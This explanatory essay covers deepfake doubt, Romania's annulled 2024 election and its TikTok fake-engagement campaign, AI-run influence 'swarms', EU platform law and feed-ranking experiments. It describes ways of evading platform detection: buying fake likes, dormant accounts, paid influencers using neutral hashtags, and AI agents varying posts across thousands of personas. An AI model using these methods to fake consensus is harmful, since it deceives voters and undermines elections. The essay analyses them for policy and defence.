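Suspicion of AI may not be the main reason people reject a recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the comments under a tweet that carried an AI-made recording during the war in Sudan. Only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned AI, while 37 per cent expressed distrust of the source. People mostly accepted or rejected the recording according to their politics. Video probably protects the truth less than it did in 2021, but the loss should be greatest where a politician already has loyal supporters who distrust the press, and where only one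 recording exists.

### Whether warnings make things worse

Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford Law School, thinks people dismissing real material as fake is a bigger danger than people falling for fakes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University adds that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may start to assume that everything is fake until somebody proves otherwise (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). If they are right, public warnings about deepfakes could help liars dismiss real recordings as fake.

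The most direct evidence that people dismiss real recordings as fake comes from two online experiments by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow, published in 2022. Telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to call political videos fake, including real ones, but no better at spotting fakes.

A general warning about fakes is a poor trade-off when most of what people see is real. Suppose a voter sees 1,000 election images, of which 66 are AI-made, the share the Canadian figures imply. If the warning makes the voter reject an extra 10% of both real and AI-made images, they would reject about 7 more AI images and 93 more real ones. Many of the 66 would be harmless memes. The warning could still be worthwhile if one of the 7 was a fake notice cancelling the vote, but a warning about that specific notice would protect the voter without leading them to reject 93 real images.

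In four of their experiments, Schiff and colleagues also asked about trust in the media. When a politician falsely called a story misinformation, trust was not measurably lower than when the politician said nothing. However, only 23 to 33 per cent of participants who saw no denial trusted the media, which left little room for trust to fall, and each participant saw only one or two such claims. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

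Saying nothing about fakes also does harm. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported in 2020 that a deepfake of Barack Obama left more British viewers uncertain than deceived, and that the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. Correcting one fake, as in Viorela Dan's experiment, shows people which recording to reject without asking them to doubt the rest.

Advice on how to check whether an image or recording is real could also do less harm than general warnings about fakes. Anyone who doubted the Detroit photograph could have looked for other pictures of the same crowd. A lone recording of a private conversation can't be checked that way. Better proof for such a recording would be provenance data, which is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made and edited.

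## Romania's annulled election of 2024 and TikTok

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote, largely because of a TikTok campaign that used fake accounts and paid influencers to make him look popular. Deepfakes played little part; the videos showed the real Georgescu riding horses, going to church and practising judo.

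Georgescu, 62, had worked for Romania's environment and foreign ministries. He wanted to cut aid to Ukraine, and he had called Ion Antonescu, the country's wartime dictator and an ally of Nazi Germany, a martyr. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, he ran without a party or headquarters, skipped the television debates and said his campaign had cost "not a single penny".

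Călin Georgescu had about 1 per cent in the polls a month before the vote, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*. AtlasIntel's poll of 15 to 20 November put him at 6.2 per cent, and Romania's domestic intelligence service, SRI (2024), cited polls from 20 and 21 November that gave him 10.6 per cent. He won 22.94 per cent. Elena Lasconi, a pro-European mayor, came second, a few thousand votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, who had 19.15 per cent.

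The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified five intelligence files. On 6 December, two days before the run-off between Georgescu and Lasconi, the court annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already started voting, and nearly 48,000 votes became void, according to Anda Iulia Solea, a lecturer in cybercrime at the University of Portsmouth.

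Romania voted again in May 2025. The election bureau refused to register Georgescu, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. George Simion, who leads the far-right party AUR, won the first round with almost 41 per cent but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, by about 46 per cent to 54.

### How the campaign made Georgescu look popular

*Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook*, by the Czech data journalist Šlerka (2025), is the fullest reconstruction of the campaign. Much of it rests on allegations by prosecutors and intelligence officers that no criminal court appears to have ruled on yet.

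Prosecutors say one network of more than 20,000 fake accounts posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, about 100 per account. A second network of 25,000 accounts became very active two weeks before the vote. SRI found that 797 of these, created since 2016, had been almost dormant until 11 November. Each account used its own IP address, according to VSquare, so TikTok could not link the accounts through a shared internet connection.

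The comments were useful because TikTok, like X, ranks posts by predicted engagement. Its formula rewards likes, comments and watch time, among other things, according to an internal document that The New York Times published in 2021. TikTok tries a new video on a small audience and shows it more widely if people respond, so a few hundred planted comments could be mistaken for a real response. Real viewers who stop to read the comments also leave the video playing, which adds to its watch time.

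Fake engagement is cheap. Šlerka's colleagues paid less than three euros for a thousand likes on a cat video, and the likes arrived within ten minutes. The website that sold them is one that prosecutors link to the Georgescu campaign.

About 130 influencers, with a combined 8 million followers, took part in a campaign sold through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform. They posted seemingly neutral messages about the election, with hashtags such as #echilibrusiverticalitate, which means roughly "balance and uprightness". Hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu then appeared under the posts. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, called this a sophisticated manipulation of TikTok's algorithm.

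An influencer's regular viewers have often liked and finished that person's videos, so a ranking model will predict that they will like the next one too, even if it is about an election. The commenters could therefore put Georgescu's name under videos that TikTok was already likely to recommend.

The neutral wording also helped the posts avoid the rules on political material. TikTok bans paid political advertising, and Romania's electoral authority had told it to identify candidates' content and who paid for it. DW's *Did TikTok influence Romania's presidential election?* (2024) reports the authority's complaint that TikTok did not enforce this against Georgescu. His rivals labelled their posts, and Solea reports an allegation that this made the posts less visible. If so, TikTok in effect penalised the candidates who followed the rules.

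Other influencers received money directly. EDMO (2025), a European network that monitors disinformation, lists payments ranging from 390 lei, about €78, to €1,000 a post. Prosecutors accuse the businessman Bogdan Peșchir of giving $879,521 to 265 people through virtual gifts on TikTok, which viewers buy during a live broadcast and the broadcaster can exchange for money. When one man offered to hand out leaflets for Georgescu, Peșchir replied that he would support the man if he broadcast live. Anyone who heard about such gifts had a reason to praise Georgescu on air.

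TikTok keeps between 50 and 70 per cent of what the buyer pays for a gift. If the prosecutors' figure is the price Peșchir paid, TikTok earned between $440,000 and $616,000 from the payments they describe as bribes.

Volunteers did much of the remaining promotion. A Telegram channel created in June 2024 supplied videos and images of Georgescu, with instructions on which software to use and how to get around TikTok's algorithm. It also sent supporters to regional groups, where volunteers ran some of the pro-Georgescu accounts. TikTok shows each upload to its own trial audience, so posting the same clip from many accounts can help it spread even if most of the copies fail.

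Georgescu's own account grew from about 20,000 followers to more than 540,000 during November. Its likes rose about sixteenfold compared with October, although he posted 29 per cent fewer videos. In the week beginning 18 November his videos gained 52 million views, nearly six for every TikTok user in Romania, though that total includes repeat views and probably some by fake accounts.

Some of this growth came from ordinary curiosity. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) counted nearly two million Google searches for his name on election night. The main hashtags about him had 1.4 billion views by the end of November and gained another 1.7 billion between the annulment and late January, while he was in the news every day. Nobody outside TikTok can say how much of the November growth came from fake accounts, and neither the court nor SRI examined how the campaign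 had affected the algorithm.

### Who was behind it

The intelligence files contained hints of Russian involvement. SRI compared the campaign to a Russian operation in Ukraine, and interior ministry officials saw similarities with Russian methods in Moldova. TikTok suspended two clusters of accounts, one of which appeared to have links to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The makers of the first network registered its accounts through a Russian email service, with addresses that all began with "ushakov" or "aleksandrov". But anyone can open a Russian email account, and the computers controlling that network appeared to be in Turkey.

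The files also described more than 85,000 cyberattacks on Romania's election systems. The French outlet Mediapart reported that Romanian investigators had traced one, on a server holding maps of polling stations, to a Russian hacking group. That is evidence of Russian interest in the election, but the attack had no connection with TikTok. In May 2025 Šlerka found that Romania had published no direct evidence of a foreign role in the TikTok campaign. That September Romania's prosecutor general accused Russia of waging hybrid warfare against the country, but no court appears to have ruled on whether Russia ran or paid for the TikTok campaign.

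VIGINUM found that companies with ties to Ukraine had paid some of the influencers, according to Ernst in *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*. Le Monde traced offers of €1,000 a clip from a supposedly South African agency to the Polish branch of a company that markets online casinos, which it linked to a Ukrainian advertising firm. Such companies work for whoever pays them, so identifying one does not show who hired it.

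The National Liberals, a mainstream party whose candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, was running against Georgescu, apparently paid for the FameUp campaign. Romania's tax authority and the news site Snoop found that a public relations agency had commissioned it for the party. The agency says it ordered a campaign to encourage voting, with the hashtag #echilibrusiseriozitate ("balance and seriousness"), and that someone changed the hashtag on FameUp's platform without its knowledge. It has filed a criminal complaint against unknown persons. FameUp denies having worked with Georgescu or promoted any candidate.

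If the agency is right, somebody hijacked a rival's campaign. Either way, the influencer posts are poor evidence of foreign interference. Iohannis, who declassified the files, had once led the National Liberals. EDMO also lists an allegation that the National Liberals misused public money, since Romanian parties receive state subsidies.

Peșchir denies financing Georgescu's campaign. He says he gave money to Georgescu's supporters but also to charities, apolitical accounts and supporters of other candidates. Georgescu, who declared no campaign spending, says he does not know Peșchir. But prosecutors claim to have messages showing that Georgescu knew of Peșchir's plans.

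TikTok's public statements changed as its investigation went on. In late November it said it had removed a network of 78 accounts that promoted Georgescu and had found no sign of covert interference. Marcus Bösch, a German researcher who studies TikTok, told DW that this contradicted the company's own counts of the fake accounts and likes it had removed. TikTok later disclosed that in December, after the vote, it had deleted a network of 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to promote Georgescu and Simion's party.

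That network had 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three per account, so hardly anyone would have seen what the accounts posted on their own pages. TikTok said the accounts had relied more on comments than on videos. It also reported that it had blocked or removed 63.8 million fake likes in Romania between September and December, but outsiders cannot estimate how much fake engagement its systems missed.

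### Whether looking popular wins votes

Researchers have found a bandwagon effect in several settings. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on 101,281 comments on a news-sharing website. They gave some comments, chosen at random, a single fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The next person to see one of these comments was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it, and after five months their scores were 25 per cent higher on average. The effect appeared for political comments but not on every subject. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

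That experiment is the closest to what the Georgescu campaign did, but clicking an arrow is much easier than choosing a president. Mike Farjam (2021) had people vote online for real political organisations and found that showing them polls beforehand gave the majority options about 7 per cent more votes. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) studied French overseas territories where people used to vote after mainland exit polls had revealed the likely winner. Knowing the likely winner cut turnout by about 11 percentage points, and those who still voted were more likely to back him.

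None of these results applies directly to Romania. Farjam and Morton studied what people do when they learn that an option is winning, but Georgescu was far behind in the polls. His apparent popularity on TikTok might have persuaded people that a vote for him would not be wasted, which matters for an outsider in a crowded field. It would also have made people aware of him, and this may have been more important. The research firm Survation surveyed Romanian TikTok users aged 18 to 35, and 73 per cent said they had seen content about him often or very often, whether or not they followed him.

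The result allows a rough estimate of how many votes manipulation on TikTok would have had to change to put Georgescu in the run-off. He finished 3.8 points ahead of Ciolacu, who was third, and about nine million people voted. Without about 340,000 of his votes, or one in six, he would have missed the run-off. About half of Romanians use TikTok, and if the same was true of voters, 4.5 million of them used it. About 7.6 per cent of those users would have had to vote for Georgescu because of the manipulation. Half that share would have been enough if they would all otherwise have voted for Ciolacu.

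This shift is much more plausible than the one needed for the Slovak recording to put Fico first. Few Romanians had an opinion of Georgescu before November, so there was little loyalty or dislike to overcome. The shift would still be large by the standards of political advertising. It would also have to come from the fake accounts and hidden payments alone, since a candidate is entitled to become popular on TikTok by posting videos people like.

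Many of his voters were angry long before they saw his videos. A 2024 survey found that up to 90 per cent of Romanians aged 18 to 35 considered politicians dishonest, and two-thirds were thinking of leaving the country. Just under a third of voters aged 18 to 24 chose him. Solea attributes his support largely to frustration with the mainstream parties.

The 2025 election is evidence that Georgescu's support did not come mainly from fake accounts. Georgescu and Simion together won just under 37 per cent in the annulled first round, and Simion alone won almost 41 per cent in the first round of the new election. If fake accounts had produced most of Georgescu's support, much of it should have disappeared when he left the race. But the annulment may have angered some people into voting for Simion, and voters whom the 2024 campaign had won over might have stayed with the far right.

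### Whether the court should have annulled the vote

The judges annulled the election because they held that irregularities throughout the campaign had distorted the vote, denied candidates equal opportunities and broken campaign finance rules. They did not find that the TikTok campaign had changed the result. SRI had already reported that one account had paid influencers $381,000, while Georgescu had declared no spending.

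Lasconi, who might well have become president in the run-off, said that the state had "trampled over democracy". *Zero evidence* (2025), a Brussels Signal opinion article, argues that the files contain little unusual for a modern campaign, since every party coordinates its volunteers on messaging apps, and that they do not even suggest foreign funding. It also mocks the idea that the 797 accounts predate TikTok. This objection is weak because SRI gave their date as "since 2016", and users of Musical.ly, an older app, kept their accounts when TikTok absorbed it in 2018.

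In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a security conference in Munich that a democracy was not very strong to begin with if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising could destroy it. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had been more careful in its criticism. In an urgent report in January 2025, it declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case but set out when a court may cancel an election. It said cancellation should be a last resort, for irregularities serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome. The court should establish the facts clearly, hear the parties and give full reasons. It should not rely solely on classified intelligence, which nobody else can check.

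The Romanian ruling does badly on most of these points. The judges acted on their own initiative, within two days of the files' release, and relied heavily on summaries by intelligence officers. The public could read the allegations in the files, but not the evidence behind them.

The best defence of the court is that it had two days before the run-off, and that a candidate who hid his funding would otherwise have benefited from doing so. Nobody can measure the effect of hidden spending on an election in two days, or perhaps ever, so judges could hardly ever enforce the rules if they had to prove that it changed the winner. The Venice Commission's wording partly allows for this, since it requires only that the irregularities were serious enough that they may have affected the outcome. The rough arithmetic suggests that they may have, but the court did not try to show it.

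No higher court has settled the question. Romania's Supreme Court rejected Georgescu's appeal in January 2025. In March the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected his complaint, because the European Convention's right to free elections applies to legislative elections, not presidential ones.

Georgescu's criminal cases will not settle it either, because none of the three is about the TikTok campaign. Romania's High Court ruled on 6 August 2026 that he could stand trial for actions against the constitutional order with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). On 3 November he was in court in a separate case about fascist propaganda (Ciobanu, 2026, *Călin Georgescu, în boxa acuzaților în procesul de propagandă legionară*). Later that month prosecutors sent him to trial for an alleged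 €1.1 million fraud (Veridica, *Călin Georgescu, trimis în judecată în dosarul de înșelăciune*). He had been in custody since 29 September, and on 25 November an appeal court was considering whether to move him to house arrest (Szabadság, 2026, *Ismét a törvényszéken Călin Georgescu*).

### What AI adds to fake popularity

Nobody has shown that AI wrote the Romanian comments. Many of the accounts posted identical hashtags and strings of emoji, which is what a simple script would produce. Platforms find coordinated accounts partly by looking for this kind of repetition.

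AI makes it easy to avoid repetition, which was one of the campaign's weaknesses. A language model can write 2.1 million different comments, each suited to the video above it. At 50 tokens per comment (tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies charge) and $1 per million tokens, they would cost about $105. The operator would still need thousands of accounts that platforms do not recognise as fake, and these would remain the main expense.

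In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions as they happen, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. They expect that one operator could run thousands of such personas, which could join a community months before an election, test millions of small variations on a message and spread the ones that work.

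Schroeder and colleagues stress the danger of false consensus most. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and they give more weight to many voices that appear independent. If a swarm posts the same opinion in a gardening group, a football forum and a parents' chat, people in each could believe that everyone is starting to agree with it. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a conditional forecast, most likely to come true where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to check who is posting.

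An earlier operation cited by Schroeder and colleagues shows how far AI would have to improve on human trolls. During the 2016 American election, one per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame this partly on the cost and slowness of human staff. But another reason may be that propaganda tends to reach people who already agree with it, and cheaper writing would not change that.

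The AI-assisted networks that companies have exposed so far look more like the old operations than like swarms:

| Operation | What the operators ran | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, before the March 2026 elections | 176 fake accounts on X that posted thousands of links | No audience figure |
| Tibetan exile elections, February 2026 | 103 accounts on X with AI cartoons attacking candidates | No audience figure |
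| Iranian fake journalists, 2025–26 | Seven invented writers, nearly 100 articles, batches of comments | Few likes or replies to the comments; one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers |
| Russian research centre in Latin America | A front organisation, fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Some claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials |

The Colombian and Tibetan cases come from *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt* (2026) by Graphika, a company that sells monitoring of influence operations. In Colombia, the accounts posted about once a minute around the clock, promoting posts both for and against the president, Gustavo Petro, and some unrelated videos. This noise made partisan posts look more widely shared than they were. Graphika's only evidence of automation there is fragments of computer code in the posts, and it infers that AI has made such scripts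 easier to write. Its evidence from the Tibetan vote is stronger. Accounts that it links to the Chinese state published attacks in English and Tibetan at the same time, which would once have required a fluent translator.

Graphika also studied Bangladesh's February 2026 election, where Facebook users shared AI videos of invented police officers and a retired Pakistani officer making claims about candidates and parties. Other fabricated videos accused the election commission of stuffing ballot boxes.

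OpenAI exposed the Iranian and Russian operations in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that, according to OpenAI's investigators, both closely resembled complex influence operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The Russian operators got most of their original research from people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators reached readers by persuading editors to publish their articles, but the comments they generated in bulk attracted little attention.

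OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The text was presumably of similar quality, so the difference probably came from who posted it. A Russian front exposed in August 2026 had copied 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked, and its typical posts drew few views, according to the security company Bitdefender.

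These cases are weak evidence that AI-run networks fail, because they include only networks that someone caught, and a swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe would be the hardest to catch. OpenAI also sees only operators who use its own models. But the cases show that state-backed groups with access to good models in 2025 and 2026 still struggled to find an audience. The Georgescu campaign might have struggled too without influencers, volunteers and a candidate many people liked.

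Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms look for coordination instead of judging whether posts are true, exclude fake engagement from their rankings and help to close down the market that sells it. The last two ideas would directly address the Romanian problem with little harm to free speech, because nobody has a right to bought likes. Detecting coordination is riskier. Georgescu's Telegram volunteers were mostly real people who followed shared instructions to promote a candidate they believed in, as members of a party's youth wing do. Flagging them all would have silenced real supporters along with the fake accounts.

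### What EU law required of TikTok

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, X, Facebook and YouTube. At least once a year, each company must assess the serious risks that its service creates, including negative effects on elections and public debate. The assessment must cover how the ranking system contributes to those risks and how people could exploit the service with fake or automated accounts.

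The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks, such as changing its ranking system. Independent auditors check its compliance every year. In 2024 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, published guidelines advising platforms to set up teams for each election that know the country and its language, to work with national authorities and to label political advertising. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them must be able to show that its own measures are equally effective.

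Before the Romanian election, TikTok would have had to consider whether someone could buy comments to get a candidate recommended, or pay influencers to campaign without disclosing the payment. It could, for example, have ignored engagement from accounts that had suddenly become active after years of inactivity. TikTok did not break the law merely because some manipulation got past its precautions. The Commission has to show that TikTok's risk assessment or precautions were inadequate, but it does not have to prove that the campaign changed any votes.

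The law does not ban praising Georgescu or spreading most false claims, and users can challenge the removal of their posts. But a company facing a large fine may remove too much in the weeks before an election, because regulators are more likely to punish it for missing a network of fake accounts than for silencing a few hundred real people.

Telegram, where the volunteers got their instructions, reported fewer than 45 million users in the EU at the time and so escaped the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act. On the eve of the 2025 run-off, it sent its users a message alleging electoral interference (Radu, *Which urgent tech lessons must the EU take from Romania's election?*). The company contacted users directly, so no ranking system was involved.

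The Commission ordered TikTok on 5 December 2024 to preserve its data on the Romanian election, and later that month opened formal proceedings over its recommendation system and its handling of political advertising and paid political content. On 8 October 2026, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting a large amount of information and evidence from the company, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). He added that other European elections could supply further evidence, and that the Commission was not trying to decide who should win.

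The maximum fine is 6 per cent of global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the limit at about $11 billion. Actual fines may be much smaller. The Commission's first fine under the law, against X in December 2025, was €120 million and came two years after it opened the case.

The Commission has got further with other complaints about TikTok, which it began investigating in February 2024, ten months before it opened the election case. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found features such as endless scrolling addictive, which TikTok called "categorically false". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (European Commission) reports a second preliminary finding, made on 6 November,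 that the feed draws vulnerable users into a stream of videos about sadness or body image. Both findings concern users' wellbeing, not elections. Before it could fine TikTok in the election case, the Commission would have to send the company preliminary findings and let it respond.

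## Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers outside TikTok can give randomly chosen people different feeds and compare their opinions some weeks later, but they can't rerun the Romanian campaign with a different feed to see whether Georgescu would still have reached the run-off.

### The 2023 experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment on 4,965 American users that produced a conservative shift. X let users choose between its ranked "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed. The polling company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, participants answered a survey, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and answering a second survey, on average seven weeks later.

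X took no part in the experiment, so the researchers relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had used their assigned feed. About 85 per cent said they had done so always or most of the time. A few hundred participants also installed a browser extension that let the researchers check, and 89 per cent of them had used the assigned feed.

Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants were on the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24 per cent were on the chronological one. Random assignment therefore turned the ranking on for about half of the chronological users and off for about half of the ranked-feed users. The others stayed where they were and served as comparison groups. The table gives percentages from the second survey:

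| | Chronological throughout | Ranking turned on | Ranked throughout | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Prioritised Republican issues such as immigration and crime | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

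People who switched to X's ranked feed used the platform more than those who stayed on the chronological one, and they ended up more conservative on all three political questions. On an index combining all of Gauthier and colleagues' questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a middle-ranked participant past about 5 per cent of the others. Participants' party identification did not change, and neither did their affective polarisation, which is how much they dislike the other party compared with their own.

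Turning the ranking off changed people's answers to political questions by at most one percentage point. This part of the experiment had about 3,760 people, three times as many as the other part, so a small sample can't explain the result. Given the published estimate and its margin of error, a liberal shift of more than about 0.03 standard deviations is unlikely.

### Why turning the ranking off did not undo its effect

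In the table, people who had newly switched to the ranked feed gave nearly the same political answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along. One possible explanation is that the feed shifts opinions within weeks and the effect then levels off, so habitual users' opinions had already shifted long before the study. But people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more interested in news than habitual users of the ranked feed.

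Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that each feed would show a participant. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. The ranked feed was about a fifth more likely to show a conservative post and 3 per cent more likely to show a liberal one. It showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists.

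Users who saw these activists started to follow some of them. Among the 2,387 participants whose lists of followed accounts the researchers collected, those who had turned the ranking on were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who had kept the chronological feed. As a result, their "Following" feeds contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts. Users who turn the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through its recommendations.

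This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence that opinions moved. The share of participants who followed any conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent, a difference of about ten people in groups of that size. The researchers never turned the ranking on for someone and then off again, so they did not observe anyone keeping a new opinion after going back. They infer that this happens from people who had used the ranked feed for an unknown length of time. The asymmetry remained after they adjusted for age, education and other known differences between the two kinds of user, but they accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it.

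The opinion shift seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The ranked feed also showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts, but their views hardly changed.

### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before the X experiment, the main evidence came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, and the researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random share of them.

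People given a chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. They spent much less time on both platforms, but Guess and colleagues detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

Other experiments in the same project also found no change in attitudes. One reduced the posts people saw from like-minded sources and another removed reshared posts, according to an interview with Andrew Guess in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* In July 2026 the collaboration reported that removing sources that repeatedly post falsehoods did not measurably change what people believed. Most users had rarely seen such sources before. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure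 to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous so far, but warns that technology companies may use it to clear themselves of blame.

The X and Meta results conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues turned off the ranked feed for Meta users and found no effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they turned it off for X users. But they also turned it on for people who had been using X without it, and only that group's opinions changed. The Meta experiment had no such group, so it could not have detected an effect that the ranked feed had on its users years earlier.

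### Whether Meta's emergency changes spoiled the experiment

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed Facebook's ranking while the experiment was running. After the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, partly by making news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not mentioned these measures in their paper. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual.

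Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 41 per cent smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent during the emergency measures.

Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate of what the normal ranking would have done. For every 100 views of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. If the emergency measures cut that number by 24 per cent, it would otherwise have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. The normal ranked feed would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but 22 per cent less instead of 41. The estimate is rough because Guess and colleagues counted all posts by accounts with repeated violations, while Bagchi and colleagues counted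 links to badly rated news sites.

The criticism is harder to assess for political attitudes. If Facebook's normal ranking makes people more hostile but the emergency version did not, the experiment would have missed that harm. Nobody can test this now, because the exact timing and effect of most of the 63 changes are not public.

The best reply is in the original paper, where Guess and colleagues warned that a different ranking system could have given different results. On that reading, they tested the ranking Facebook was running at the time, including its emergency measures. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it does not do much to defend the conclusion some people drew from it, that ranking in general has little political effect.

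The dispute has since moved on to Meta's role. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a letter answering two of the academics on the project, argues that industry control of the data makes such findings hard to check, and that the published papers should have mentioned the emergency measures. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company that knows it is being studied could change how it ranks posts to look better, though they do not accuse Meta of doing so.

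### What engagement ranking amplifies

An audit compares the posts in two feeds without changing what anyone sees. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2023 audit of Twitter. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

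The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Anger rose most, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Reading the ranked tweets also made people feel worse about the other party.

When asked whether they would like to see more tweets of the same kind, participants rated the ranked selection only slightly higher than the chronological one, and they rated its political tweets lower. This weakens the defence that an engagement-ranked feed merely gives people what they want. Part of the reason may be that people reply to posts they object to, as the 715 X users in the later study did.

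Other audits are less critical of ranked feeds. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes a three-week study in which X's ranked feed contained less news than the chronological feed, but the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. This may be compatible with the findings of Milli and colleagues, who rated every kind of tweet, including insults from strangers, while the later study looked only at news.

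The conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found is older than Musk's ownership. Twitter had kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed for years as a comparison group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used this group to measure the effect of ranking in seven countries, and in six of them ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

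An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, avoids the problem of a company changing the ranking during the study. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady's team assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed the team built to maximise engagement showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

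### Pushing hostile posts down the feed

Switching someone to a chronological feed changes everything in it at once, so opposing effects could cancel out. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content. *Science* published the results in 2025.

Researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted a person's "For You" feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. The extension then reordered the posts, which added about three seconds to the feed's loading time.

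Companies rarely cooperate with experiments of this kind, as Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen point out in CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). The extension worked without X's help, but only on desktop computers, so the results do not cover people who read X on their phones.

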